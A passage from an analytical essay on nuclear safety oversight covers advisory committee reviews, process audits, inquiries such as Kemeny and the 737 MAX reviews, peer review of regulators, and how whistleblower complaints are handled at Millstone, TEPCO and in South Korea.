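Critics say the committee slows licensing. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, calls the committee's reviews lengthy and often redundant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a group that promotes advanced reactors, recommended merging duplicate meetings of the subcommittees and the full committee.

Bowen and colleagues used licences that the NRC had issued since 2000 to test the complaint about delay. They compared the time between the staff's draft evaluation and the committee's letter with the length of the whole process, counted from when the application was accepted. An early site permit approves a location, a construction permit allows a company to build but not operate a reactor, and a combined licence allows it to do both.

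| Type of licence | Number | Average time from draft to letter | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 6 | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Combined licence | 8 | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Construction permit | 2 | 2.3 months | 11.3% |

The two construction permits were for test reactors of the same design, built by Kairos Power. The committee reviewed the first in 3.1 months and the second in 1.4 months, which suggests that it can work faster when it already knows a design.

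The committee recommended an action for only one of the six early site permits, the one for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. It wanted the staff to be clearer about explosions from transport accidents on the river, and the staff asked the applicant for more analysis. If all the time spent on the response counts, the review took up between 16% and 24% of the licensing process. That probably overstates the review's share, because the staff took even longer to finish their evaluation for another site where the committee recommended no action.

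These percentages are small partly because a combined licence took 85 months on average. Under the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300, the same two and a half months would be about 14% of the time available. The case for shortening reviews is therefore stronger than it was under the historical timelines, although 14% is still a modest share of the time if the committee finds something important.

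The committee's direct cost is low. In each of the four years with published figures, it spent $5.4 million to $6.3 million and wrote 22 to 30 reports. That is $183,000 to $245,000 a report. Most of the money pays for permanent staff. Members may work at most 130 days a year, and in 2023 they cost about $70,000 each.

The average is a poor guide to any single report, because one may follow two meetings and another dozens. The NRC does not publish the cost of individual reviews, and it told Bowen and colleagues that it had no breakdown of the hours its staff spent dealing with the committee on recent construction permits. Applicants' costs are not public either. Bowen and colleagues think these hidden costs may match or exceed the committee's own budget.

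The delay figures are similarly incomplete because they are measured from the draft evaluation, and much of the committee's work comes earlier. The South Texas project went through 22 subcommittee meetings. The dates alone don't show whether these ran alongside the staff's work, which may have added little delay, or whether engineers had to stop and prepare for each one, which may have added a good deal.

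The committee has cut some of this work itself. After eight reviews of licence renewals, it dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee meeting, which reduced the time applicants and NRC staff spent with it by two-thirds. Bowen and colleagues would go further and let the committee decline reviews of familiar designs. They want the committee to decide, because NRC staff might prefer to avoid having their analysis examined. A lawyer for General Electric made the same argument to Congress in 1962, and the NRC proposed such a law in 1975.

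### What an 85% adoption rate means

In its report for 2023, the committee said that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85% of its recommendations that year and would adopt the rest in part. By that account, the agency rejected none outright.

The adoption rate comes from the committee itself and includes some promises. Even an accurate rate would not measure the committee's influence, because the NRC might have done the same things anyway. Suppose an agency adopts 85 of one committee's 100 recommendations but had already planned to do 80 of them. That committee has changed five decisions. If the agency adopts only 40 of another committee's 100 recommendations but had planned just 10 of those, the second committee has changed 30 decisions.

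A committee can also raise the share of its recommendations that are accepted by asking for less. Members who know the staff well can guess what the staff will accept, and may leave out a recommendation they expect the staff to oppose. A letter advising the NRC to issue a licence the staff already favour can count as a success. Counting accepted recommendations also gives a request to clarify a paragraph in a report the same weight as a request to strengthen a containment building.

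The adoption rate can also understate the committee's influence. An engineer who expects hard questions in a public meeting may fix a weak calculation beforehand, leaving the committee nothing to recommend. This effect might well be larger than the effect of the committee's letters, but the adoption rate doesn't measure it.

A reviewer could learn more by comparing the draft evaluation with the final one and finding out who first suggested each change. At Grand Gulf, for instance, the final evaluation contains the extra analysis of river accidents that followed the committee's recommendation. The reviewer could do this for a sample of licences and have engineers grade each change by its importance to safety. This would take some work, but the NRC already publishes most of the documents.

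### Committees that watch the operator

A committee that advises the company running a plant can look at daily operation as well as licensing decisions.

Many American nuclear companies have a nuclear safety review board. Its members are usually senior managers and outside specialists, who visit the plant a few times a year, study its recent problems and report to the company's top nuclear executive. They can often see internal records that an outsider would struggle to get. But the company chooses the members, and the public rarely learns what they reported.

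The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee is more public. It dates from a 1988 settlement over what customers would pay for power from Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. California's governor, attorney general and energy commission chair each appoint one of its three members, for staggered three-year terms. The members inspect the plant, question its managers at public meetings and publish an annual report with recommendations, to which the company that runs the plant replies. They cannot order the company to do anything, but the company does not choose them, which removes one of the main weaknesses of an internal board.

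British law requires every holder of a nuclear site licence to have a committee of this kind. Condition 13 of the standard licence calls for a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the company's operations. The company must refer certain safety matters to it, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can add others. The regulator approves the committee's terms of reference and receives a record of each meeting. Because the committee may have only one independent member, its value depends heavily on what happens to its advice.

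British companies also have the full-time internal checkers described earlier, who report on how the whole organisation performs. The Safety Directors Forum recommends that the chair of the board, the chief executive or another director endorse the checkers' written mandate, and that the mandate list anything they may not examine. It treats compliance with the rules as only the starting point for judging performance. The safety committee has the narrower task of advising on particular proposals before the company acts on them.

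### What the decision-maker owes in return

The duty to respond varies between these bodies. What matters most is who finds out when a decision-maker rejects the advice.

| Body | Who receives the advice | What they must do | Who learns of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS | The NRC | Staff reply in writing to recommended actions; commissioners settle disagreements | The public, because the letters and replies are usually published |
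| Condition 13 committee | The company that holds the licence | Tell the regulator if it intends to reject any advice, and why | The Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Secretary of Energy | Accept or reject each formal recommendation in writing by a deadline | The public and Congress |

Condition 13 has the most practical design because a manager who wants to reject the committee's advice must explain her reasons to an official who can stop the work. She may be right, and the regulator may agree with her.

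The Defense Board's procedure is the most formal. By law, the board first sends the secretary a draft and allows time for comments. It then publishes the recommendation, and the secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. If he rejects it, the board can reaffirm or revise it, and he must then make a final decision and publish his reasons. If he accepts it, he must send the board a plan for carrying it out, normally within 90 days, and report to Congress if the work will take more than a year. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Memorandum of Understanding* (Doane, 2019) describes an agreement, first made in 1990, that lets the board call on NRC staff and the ACRS for technical help in preparing its advice.

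None of this guarantees timely action, as the board's Recommendation 94-1 showed. When the United States stopped making plutonium for weapons, the Department of Energy left large amounts of it in tanks, pipes and ageing containers. In May 1994 the board recommended that, within two to three years, the department convert the more dangerous materials into a form safe to store. The secretary accepted the recommendation in August.

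By January 2000 so much of the work remained that the board issued a second recommendation about it. At Hanford, one of the main sites, workers finished stabilising and packaging the plutonium in early 2004, nearly ten years after the first recommendation, 94-1. A table of adoption rates would list 94-1 as a success from its fourth month, years before that work was finished.

The board could at least point to an accepted recommendation and a plan with dates, and Congress could ask why the department had missed those dates. This probably helped, although the department also had its own reasons to clean up Hanford. An agency that must respond to a recommendation should also have to report its progress until the work is finished. The board's recent vacancies matter partly because they have left it without the power to start this procedure.

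### Would a veto be better?

The Detroit dispute is the obvious case to cite for giving the committee a veto. The country's best-qualified reviewers said they did not know whether a reactor was safe, and the AEC approved its construction anyway. The AEC also had a duty to promote nuclear power, so it was badly placed to weigh their doubts. If the committee had held a veto, the builders would have had to wait for better evidence.

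But a veto stops sound designs as well as dangerous ones. Suppose that a regulator's staff have approved 1,000 designs, 10 of which are dangerous. A committee objects to 8 of the 10 and, by mistake, to 50 of the 990 sound ones. With a veto, it blocks all 58. If it can only advise, the regulator must decide which of the 58 objections to accept. A regulator that accepts 7 of the 8 good objections and 5 of the 50 mistaken ones blocks nearly as many dangerous designs as the veto would, and a tenth as many sound ones. These numbers are invented, but most objections will be mistaken whenever dangerous designs are rare enough.

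Suppose the regulator badly wants the reactors built and heeds only one of the eight good objections. Advice has then failed, and the veto looks much better. If a single accident could kill thousands of people, preventing it may justify 50 needless delays. So the choice between advice and a veto depends on whether the decision-maker can tell a good objection from a bad one and is willing to act on it. Requiring the decision-maker to give written reasons helps with both, because other engineers can point out when the reasons are poor.

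A veto would also change how the reviewers behave. A member with a tentative doubt can now raise it in a letter, and the staff can look into it. She might keep quiet if raising it meant halting a project worth billions of dollars. Other members would be too quick to block safe plants, since people are much more likely to remember a reviewer who approved a plant that had a disaster than one who delayed a safe plant. The NRC would also have more reason to appoint agreeable members, so a veto might make the ACRS less independent even though the committee would look stronger.

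Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) work part-time and do not have to run a plant or a licensing programme. If they could block a licence, an operator might treat their approval as proof that a plant is safe, even though the operator is supposed to be primarily responsible for safety.

Advice with a duty to respond seems better than a veto for most licensing decisions. Piqua's applicant accepted a stronger containment without anyone vetoing the plant, and Congress chose publicity over a veto after seeing advice fail at Detroit. But this arrangement relies on there being time to argue, and nobody can reconsider a decision that takes effect at once and cannot be undone. For such decisions, a limited hold makes more sense, under which the decision-maker cannot go ahead until it has published its answer and someone outside has had a fixed time to read it.

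That outsider also needs the power to act. In Britain, a rejection under condition 13 goes to a regulator that can shut the operation down, so the committee doesn't need a veto. In 1956 the AEC was itself the regulator that rejected the advice. Congress could read the committee's later reports, but it wasn't equipped to judge each reactor. If the body that rejects the advice is also the highest technical authority, publishing its reasons may be the only check, and it works only if someone qualified reads them.

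## Auditing the regulator's own way of reviewing

When a regulator publishes its reasons for one decision, outsiders can judge that decision but learn little about how the regulator usually decides. Finding that out requires a process audit, which examines how the regulator reached a number of past decisions. In the invented valve case, an engineer repeating the review would ask whether the valve will open in hot steam, while an auditor would ask how the regulator came to accept a cold-water test and whether it could have made the same mistake with other equipment.

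### How a process audit works

Auditors choose past decisions at random from a full list, so that the regulator cannot steer them towards its best work. They may add cases that look risky, such as approvals given just before a restart. They should count these separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make errors look more common than they are.

The size of the sample limits what the auditors can conclude. If a fraction p of all decisions contain a serious fault, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So auditors who find no serious faults in 60 decisions can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. If they find none in 12 decisions, the limit is about 22%. Both figures assume that the auditors notice every serious fault in the decisions they review. If they notice only half, the limit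 for 60 decisions rises to about 10%.

The auditors then follow each decision through the files, from the evidence to the signature.

| What they trace | Question in the valve case | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What test data did the reviewer have? | The reviewer saw only the operator's summary |
| Delegation | Who did the analysis that the regulator relied on? | Nobody at the regulator can explain it |
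| Waivers | Did anyone excuse the operator from testing in steam? | The exemption has no reasons or no end date |
| Objections | What happened when the regulator's engineer refused to concur? | A manager closed the objection without answering it |

Finally, the auditors look for causes. Suppose a manager did close the engineer's objection without an answer. Asking why he was able to do so would do more good than recommending a reprimand. Perhaps the agency's software lets anyone close an objection without a reply. Changing the software would protect the next engineer too. A year or two later, the auditors should draw a new sample to see whether the change worked.

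A process audit can still miss a bad decision if the paperwork is in order. If everyone signed in the right order and recorded that the operator had used the approved method, the audit may find nothing wrong even though the valve under review will not open in steam. At least one auditor therefore needs to know enough engineering to notice questions the reviewers should have asked but didn't.

### Three Mile Island and the committee that followed

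On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed a 12-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. He gave them six months to examine both the accident and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing, inspection and enforcement. Congress let them subpoena witnesses, and their staff took more than 150 formal depositions.

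They found that people at the NRC and in the industry had recognized the danger before the accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators might make this mistake. The next month, an engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions. Neither the company nor the NRC passed these warnings on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

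The Kemeny Commission also criticised how the NRC handled "generic" problems, meaning those that affected many plants. Once the NRC had labelled a problem generic, it could license a plant without first resolving the problem there. The commission suspected that the label was a convenient way to put off difficult decisions. An auditor who checked one licence at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

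The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, and a permanent committee to monitor both the agency's and the industry's performance. The president would appoint up to 15 people to the committee, including at least one state governor and some members of the public. It would have its own staff and report to the president and Congress at least once a year. The commission also wanted the ACRS to be able to start work on new regulations and demand formal answers. The NRC's 2026 rule removes the weaker version of that power that the ACRS had.

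Carter kept the NRC's five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. In March 1980 he created the Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee by executive order, with Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a former member of the Kemeny Commission, as its chairman. The committee advised the president on how well the NRC, other authorities and the industry were carrying out the improvements.

The committee no longer existed by the end of 1982. Unlike the ACRS, it had no statute to protect it. The NRC took years to carry out many of its post-accident reforms, so the committee could not check most of the results.

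### The shutdown at Chalk River

The NRU research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, produced a large share of the world's medical isotopes. Its operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shut it down for routine maintenance in November 2007. The reactor then stayed shut because AECL had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply built to withstand earthquakes. The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, had believed this work was finished. AECL did not think its licence required the connection.

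Hospitals began to run short of isotopes. In December Parliament passed a law that let the reactor run for 120 days without the connection, and in January the government removed Linda Keen as the regulator's president. The regulator and AECL then hired Talisman International, an American consultancy, to find out how the misunderstanding arose.

The reviewers were well qualified. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades* includes their résumés, which show that Hugh Thompson worked for the NRC from 1975 to 1999 and Jon Johnson from 1978 to 2003, both rising to senior posts. Neither had made the decisions under review, but both had spent most of their careers as regulators, so they may have shared some of the Canadian regulator's assumptions.

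The reviewers asked how AECL and the regulator could hold different beliefs about the same licence for so long, which they could answer without settling how dangerous the unconnected pumps were. In 2008 they reported failings on both sides. The licensing documents did not clearly set out which upgrades AECL had to complete, and the regulator relied too much on individual experts' knowledge and too little on written procedures. The two organisations drew up a joint plan in response. It is awkward for reviewers to blame only one party when both are paying them. Still, a vague licence is a fault on both sides, because either could have asked for clearer wording.

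### What the aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor.

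The FAA asked Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, to lead a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. They traced MCAS through the certification process and reported in October 2019. Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete system in its certification documents, and the FAA's engineers knew too little about it to judge the company's work independently. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

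The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development but had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. Within the FAA, flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reviewed the certification system as a whole and was much more reassuring. It concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, though it suggested improvements. Both reviews could be right, because a system can work for most aircraft and fail badly for one. But the people who followed a single design through the files learned more about how delegation could fail.

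In December 2020 Congress ordered an expert panel to further review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority. The panel's 24 members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024 they made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against the unit's members. Some chances to retaliate remained, even though Boeing now had an ombudsperson for those members.

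Two days after the report came out, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to address the findings of the panel and of the FAA's own factory audit. The FAA acted quickly, but the panel had reported almost five years after the second crash. The panel also focused mostly on Boeing, although the earlier reviews had found serious weaknesses at the FAA.

### Regulators who review each other

A government can also ask the IAEA to organise a review of its nuclear regulator without waiting for an accident. The host country first compares its own arrangements with the IAEA's safety standards. A team of experienced regulators from other countries then reads the documents, interviews staff and observes inspections. The team makes a recommendation where the country falls short of a standard and a suggestion where it could do better. A team normally returns a few years later to check progress.

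Britain had such a review in October 2019. According to *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review published by BEIS, the department then responsible for energy, the visiting experts made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions to 16 regulators and government departments. Eleven of these applied to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The visitors wanted ONR to consult the public properly on significant regulatory decisions, and it agreed to do so. They also raised concerns about staffing at the Health and Safety Executive, whose radiation specialists could earn up to 37% less than their counterparts elsewhere because of limits on public-sector pay. A regulator cannot easily fix such a pay gap by itself, so it helps to have foreign experts raise the problem with the government.

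The foreign reviewers understand the work and do not depend on the host for promotion. However, they come by invitation, and ONR lends its own experts to review other countries' regulators. People who take turns reviewing each other may be too polite. They also spend much of their time checking that the right arrangements exist, which is easier than finding out whether staff follow them under pressure. The 2007 review of Japan's regulator did not prevent the failures that led to the Fukushima accident.

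### The rusty pipe at Byron

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, set up in 1989, examines the agency's performance as well as complaints about its staff. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite* describes a dispute in which a former investigator for the office accused it of protecting the agency.

On 19 October 2007 a worker at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois was cleaning rust off a large steel pipe with a wire brush when it gave way. The pipe carried cooling water for emergency equipment, and both reactors had to shut down for 12 days. The NRC sent a team to find out whether the plant's owner, Exelon, could have prevented the break. George Mulley, chief investigator for the NRC's inspector general, led a separate team that asked whether the NRC's inspectors should have caught the problem.

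The pipe wall was originally 0.375 inches thick. Over three tests, Exelon's engineers lowered the minimum thickness they would accept to 0.03 inches, about a twelfth of the original. Mulley's team found that the NRC's inspectors at the plant had not checked this work, and that the agency had documented no inspections of the piping between 2000 and 2007. The inspectors had carried out the required number of equipment checks and said they had been busy with other things. The NRC also knew about a similar break at the Vandellòs plant in Spain but had not told its field inspectors.

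In 2009 Mulley submitted a draft concluding that the NRC had provided "little meaningful regulatory oversight" of corrosion in the system. He said he heard nothing for a year. In September 2010 the office issued a thoroughly rewritten report. It still called the NRC's oversight unsuccessful and its guidance to inspectors too vague. But it said the inspectors had been unaware of the problem because Exelon had failed to analyse it correctly, and it left out Vandellòs. Reports of this kind normally go to Congress and the public, but the office marked this one for internal use. A reporter obtained it through a freedom of information request.

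Mulley said the inspector general's office had withheld the report to hide the NRC's shortcomings. Another former employee, speaking anonymously, said the office had become reluctant to investigate anything controversial. Joseph McMillan, the assistant inspector general for investigations, replied that the office still pursued cases vigorously. He acknowledged disagreements about Byron but stood by the report. He would not answer detailed questions because the matter had gone to the council that can investigate inspectors general. The NRC said it had improved its procedures after its own review, telling inspectors to give priority to equipment that was hard to reach or kept deteriorating.

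The two versions relied on similar facts, so part of the dispute was about how to divide the blame. An office is entitled to edit a draft it thinks is too harsh, and these inspectors had met their formal requirements. But Exelon's poor analysis does not explain why nobody at the NRC checked it, which was what Mulley's team had set out to discover. Nor does it justify leaving out the Spanish warning. The office also kept the report internal, which made it harder for others to judge who was right. An audit office that changes its investigators' conclusions should have to publish its reasons, as a regulator should when it rejects outside advice.

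Mulley and the office also disagreed about an investigation into how the NRC predicted the damage from an aircraft hitting a plant. After a tip in 2007 that the method was out of date, investigators consulted outside experts, who agreed. The NRC's own experts insisted that the method was accurate. Mulley wanted to report the dispute without deciding who was right. The office closed the case without a report, which McMillan said was proper. Mulley had a good point, because an auditor does not need to settle a technical argument to show that a regulator has not answered it.

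### Temporary inquiries and standing bodies

The Kemeny Commission could be blunt partly because its members did not have to work with the NRC afterwards. An inspector general's staff deal with the same agency year after year and may grow cautious without anyone telling them to. Temporary inquiries can also attract people who would not take a permanent job in an audit office.

Inquiries into regulators usually begin after a disaster, which is their main weakness. Suppose that a regulator leaves 100 objections unanswered and one of them concerns a fault that later causes an accident. The inquiry will examine that objection closely but may never find the other 99, so it cannot easily tell whether the regulator made one mistake or routinely ignored objections. Investigators who know about the accident are also likely to think the warnings were clearer than they seemed at the time. A standing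 body can avoid both problems by sampling ordinary decisions before anything goes wrong, and it will still exist to check the regulator's promised reforms when they are due.

A small permanent office with a statutory basis therefore seems the best choice for routine audits. Every few years, a team from another country or industry could repeat some of its work to help show whether the office had become too lenient. A serious accident would still need a separate inquiry, because the permanent auditors might also have missed the warning signs.

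### Who checks Britain's nuclear regulator

Britain divides this work among several bodies. ONR's board oversees its strategy and resources, but the chief nuclear inspector, who has also been its chief executive since 2021, is responsible for regulatory matters. BEIS describes how the government's internal auditors examine areas such as budgeting, IT projects and risk management. ONR largely checks its own technical judgements, through a three-tier system of internal assurance and reviews by colleagues in the same specialism.

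The law that created ONR required the 2022 review of the regulator. An independent reviewer led it, with a team from two government departments. They read documents, held discussions with ONR and interviewed more than 40 people outside it. They concluded that ONR was effective and proposed no change to its form or functions.

In a 2021 survey, 88% of the people and organisations that deal with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) called it independent, but only 64% called it consistent. Some interviewees said that inspectors had given different advice about similar issues on the same site. The review recommended that ONR check whether its assurance processes could resolve such inconsistencies. It also asked ONR to address a hierarchy that could make junior staff and specialists less confident about challenging their seniors.

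The reviewers tried to trace one enforcement case, at the Heysham 2 power station. ONR had published the original notice, its extension and the confirmation of compliance in different places on its website, and its enforcement log showed only one of the three. An auditor could learn a lot from a random sample of such cases. However, most of the review's evidence about consistency came from surveys and interviews, so it is better evidence of what people thought of ONR's decisions than of how good those decisions were.

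Three years later, the prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist, to lead a review with a very different emphasis. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, argued that regulators were often too cautious, at great cost to the public. In one case he traced a safety target back to its source. British guidance treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. The standard radiation model puts the risk of death at 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. The corresponding dose is

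0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

In 2006 the regulator lowered its radiation dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Defenders of the targets say they only tell inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton replied that companies and regulators treat the targets as goals to reach. This kind of audit is useful because it shows how a target can become stricter without new evidence of danger.

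His case studies are weaker evidence. In one, inspectors questioned how high a reactor design would lift its spent fuel, and one proposed alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. They eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. This may well have wasted money, but the review does not directly cite the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. He also did not choose the cases at random, so they cannot show how often ONR is too cautious or whether it is sometimes too lenient.

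Fingleton proposed that ONR and the Environment Agency each appoint someone from outside the relevant team to challenge overly conservative decisions on important projects. If a dispute was escalated, the people deciding it would have to consider the challenger's views. This would cost little and could start at once. But a challenger who looks only for excessive caution will not address decisions that are too lax, so it would be better to let the same person challenge both kinds of mistake.

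He also wanted a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members, which would have the final say on major decisions and could hold public hearings. The chief nuclear inspector would preside, with a deputy taking over where there was a conflict. The Treasury would fund the commission, and the prime minister would appoint its independent members. It could overrule ONR, which most review bodies cannot do, but the head of ONR would normally chair it.

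For military nuclear work, he proposed repeating less of the technical review. The first group of checkers would do most of the engineering review. The second would mainly check the process but re-examine high-risk areas, and the third would check that management and governance worked. This makes sense if later reviewers are repeating the same analysis with the same assumptions. But the second group would have to choose the high-risk areas well, because a mistake elsewhere could go unnoticed if the paperwork was in order.

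The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, promised legislation for a Nuclear Commission by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allows. The government says the Commission's job will be to resolve issues on which regulators cannot agree. That would help with deadlocks, but regulators who share a mistaken assumption would have no disagreement to refer to it. ONR (2026) welcomed the plan.

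The government also planned a panel of senior leaders and independent experts to hold regulators, industry and ministers to account for carrying out the reforms. The energy department, which promotes nuclear power, would chair it. The 2022 review had praised the practice of having the Department for Work and Pensions oversee ONR, because this kept the regulator at a distance from the department responsible for nuclear policy. The new panel would oversee reforms rather than individual safety decisions, which Fingleton insisted must stay free from outside intervention. But ONR would have to show a panel led by the energy department that it was becoming less cautious. Neither the panel nor the commission would have the job of sampling ONR's past approvals to see whether any had been granted too easily.

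## How ombudsman offices take in and investigate safety complaints

Auditors can sample only recorded decisions. In the invented valve case, the regulator has no record that the test figure was copied, so it will probably find out only if the engineer who noticed calls. Its staff must then take down the complaint, protect her name, judge how urgent it is, choose an investigator and reach a finding. After that, they have to get the fault fixed, tell her the result and check that nobody has punished her. Companies and regulators in the United States, Japan and South Korea have had problems with several of these steps.

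### Getting a complaint in at Millstone

NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) describes a failed complaints programme at the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut. In January 1996 the company that ran the reactors concluded that its programme for employees' safety concerns did not work. Its own reviews had reached similar conclusions since 1991. Managers tended to punish people who raised concerns instead of rewarding them. Many workers took their concerns to the NRC instead, which received an average of 42 allegations a year about the site, and others apparently kept quiet.

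The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, reports that safety problems built up at Millstone because workers feared retaliation. The NRC fined the company a then-record $2.1 million, and the cost of repairs during a long shutdown nearly bankrupted its owner.

In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company, before restarting any of the reactors, to hire an outside organisation to oversee its handling of employees' concerns. The order required this organisation to encourage any worker who brought it a safety concern to tell the company first. If he would not, it had to encourage him to tell the NRC. If he refused that too, it had to take the complaint itself and forward it to the NRC.

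Taking a complaint to the company first keeps responsibility with the operator, but it also sends a frightened worker back to the managers he fears. The last step was therefore essential, because it let a worker who trusted only the outsiders bring a hazard to the attention of someone who could keep the plant shut.

Rules about scope can also exclude complaints. In the mid-1990s, a council of company managers, campaigners and neutral outsiders began mediating whistleblower cases at Hanford. It could take only cases about health, safety or the environment, and only those involving contractors that had signed its charter. Government Executive's *Healing Hanford* (1999) describes five pipe fitters who, according to their lawyers, lost their jobs for raising safety concerns. Their case never reached the council, partly because the site was changing contractors. Such limits exist for good reasons,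 but a worker may not learn about the limits until an office turns her away.

The people who take complaints may also come under pressure. Cary, in *Hanford whistleblower lawsuit alleges time card fraud, other issues were buried*, reports on a lawsuit by a former coordinator of a Hanford contractor's complaints programme. She alleges that a senior manager told her the company could not have any more cases of time card fraud, and that the company later fired her for pursuing employees' complaints. The company said it fired her for breaching confidentiality and misleading investigators. These are claims in a lawsuit, and most of the examples concern money rather than safety, but a company can reduce the number of recorded complaints of either kind by discouraging the person who records them.

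### The letter to Japan's regulator

On 3 July 2000 an employee of General Electric International, which inspected reactors for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator, giving his name and address. According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), he said TEPCO had falsified reports about cracks in a reactor shroud, a steel cylinder around the core, at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, says he also reported cracks in a steam dryer and said edited videotapes hid the repairs.

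The regulator told TEPCO the next day to check for irregular reports, and TEPCO replied the same day that it could not confirm any. An inspection in September also found nothing. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* cites unnamed sources who said TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment, which may explain why. An investigator who suspects that a company has falsified records should secure them before telling the company about the complaint. General Electric had carried out the inspections, so its copies would have been an obvious place to start.

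On 25 December the regulator asked TEPCO to look again, and this time it enclosed signed documents from the informant and records of his conversations with officials, which included his name. This broke the government's own policy. The Japan Times relied on unnamed sources, but their account is specific about dates and documents. The regulator could have sent a typed summary instead, because TEPCO only needed to know which equipment and reports to check. The officials may simply have thought that TEPCO could not respond to evidence it had not seen.

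The scandal became public in 2002, and Japan passed a general whistleblower protection law two years later. The law on nuclear reactors also provides a reporting system, through which the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, received a more recent case. According to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, the authority learned in February 2025 that Chubu Electric had selected data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The company had presented the data in an inspection it had to pass before restarting the plant.

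The authority normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept this case quiet to protect the informant and investigate carefully. It questioned Chubu Electric from May, and in December the company confirmed the misconduct. As far as is publicly known, officials checked the facts with the company for those seven months without revealing their source, though one case cannot show that leaks have stopped.

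The Millstone order limited a complainant's name to people who needed to know it, but the outside organisation could not withhold it from the NRC. Investigators may well need to question the complainant themselves. The arrangement protects complainants only if the regulator also keeps their names confidential, and the Japanese informant's name leaked from a regulator.

### Sorting 200 complaints

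Most offices receive more complaints than they can investigate fully, so they have to prioritize. They should first consider how soon the alleged fault could hurt someone and how badly. How convincing the complaint sounds should matter less at this stage, because a worried technician may describe a real hazard poorly.

Suppose an office receives 200 complaints in a year and 4 of them concern serious hazards. Its staff use a quick screen that passes 90% of the serious complaints and 20% of the rest. On average, the number they send to investigation is

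0.9 × 4 + 0.2 × 196 = 3.6 + 39.2 = 42.8.

Only 3.6 of these roughly 43 complaints, or about 8%, are serious. The numbers are invented, but any screen that makes some mistakes will produce a low percentage when serious complaints are rare enough.

The complaints channel can still be worth investigators' time despite that figure. The staff have found nine-tenths of the serious hazards while investigating about a fifth of the complaints, or about 12 investigations for each serious hazard. If each investigation cost $62,000, the average for a case at the first Hanford council, finding one serious hazard would cost about $740,000. That is a lot of money, but much less than Millstone's fine, even before counting the cost of the shutdown.

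The office could improve its percentage by being stricter. A screen that passed only half of the serious complaints and 5% of the rest would send on about 12 complaints, of which 17% would be serious. The rate would double, but the office would miss two of the four hazards. So a manager who judges the staff by their substantiation rate may be encouraging them to screen out serious complaints.

A low substantiation rate doesn't show that the channel is useful, since the office might be missing every serious hazard. Checking a random sample of rejected complaints will rarely settle this. The first screen rejects about 157 complaints, and if one of them is serious, a sample of 20 has only a 13% chance of including it. It would be better for a second engineer, ideally with a different background, to skim all the rejected complaints.

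In November 2012, the South Korean government announced that suppliers had provided parts with forged quality certificates for at least five nuclear reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. The following May, an anonymous whistleblower led inspectors to control cables that had received certificates despite failing their safety tests. These cables are supposed to carry signals to the reactor's control systems in an accident. After this tip, the regulator shut down two reactors and delayed the startup of two more, leaving only 13 of the country's 23 reactors running, according to Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013).

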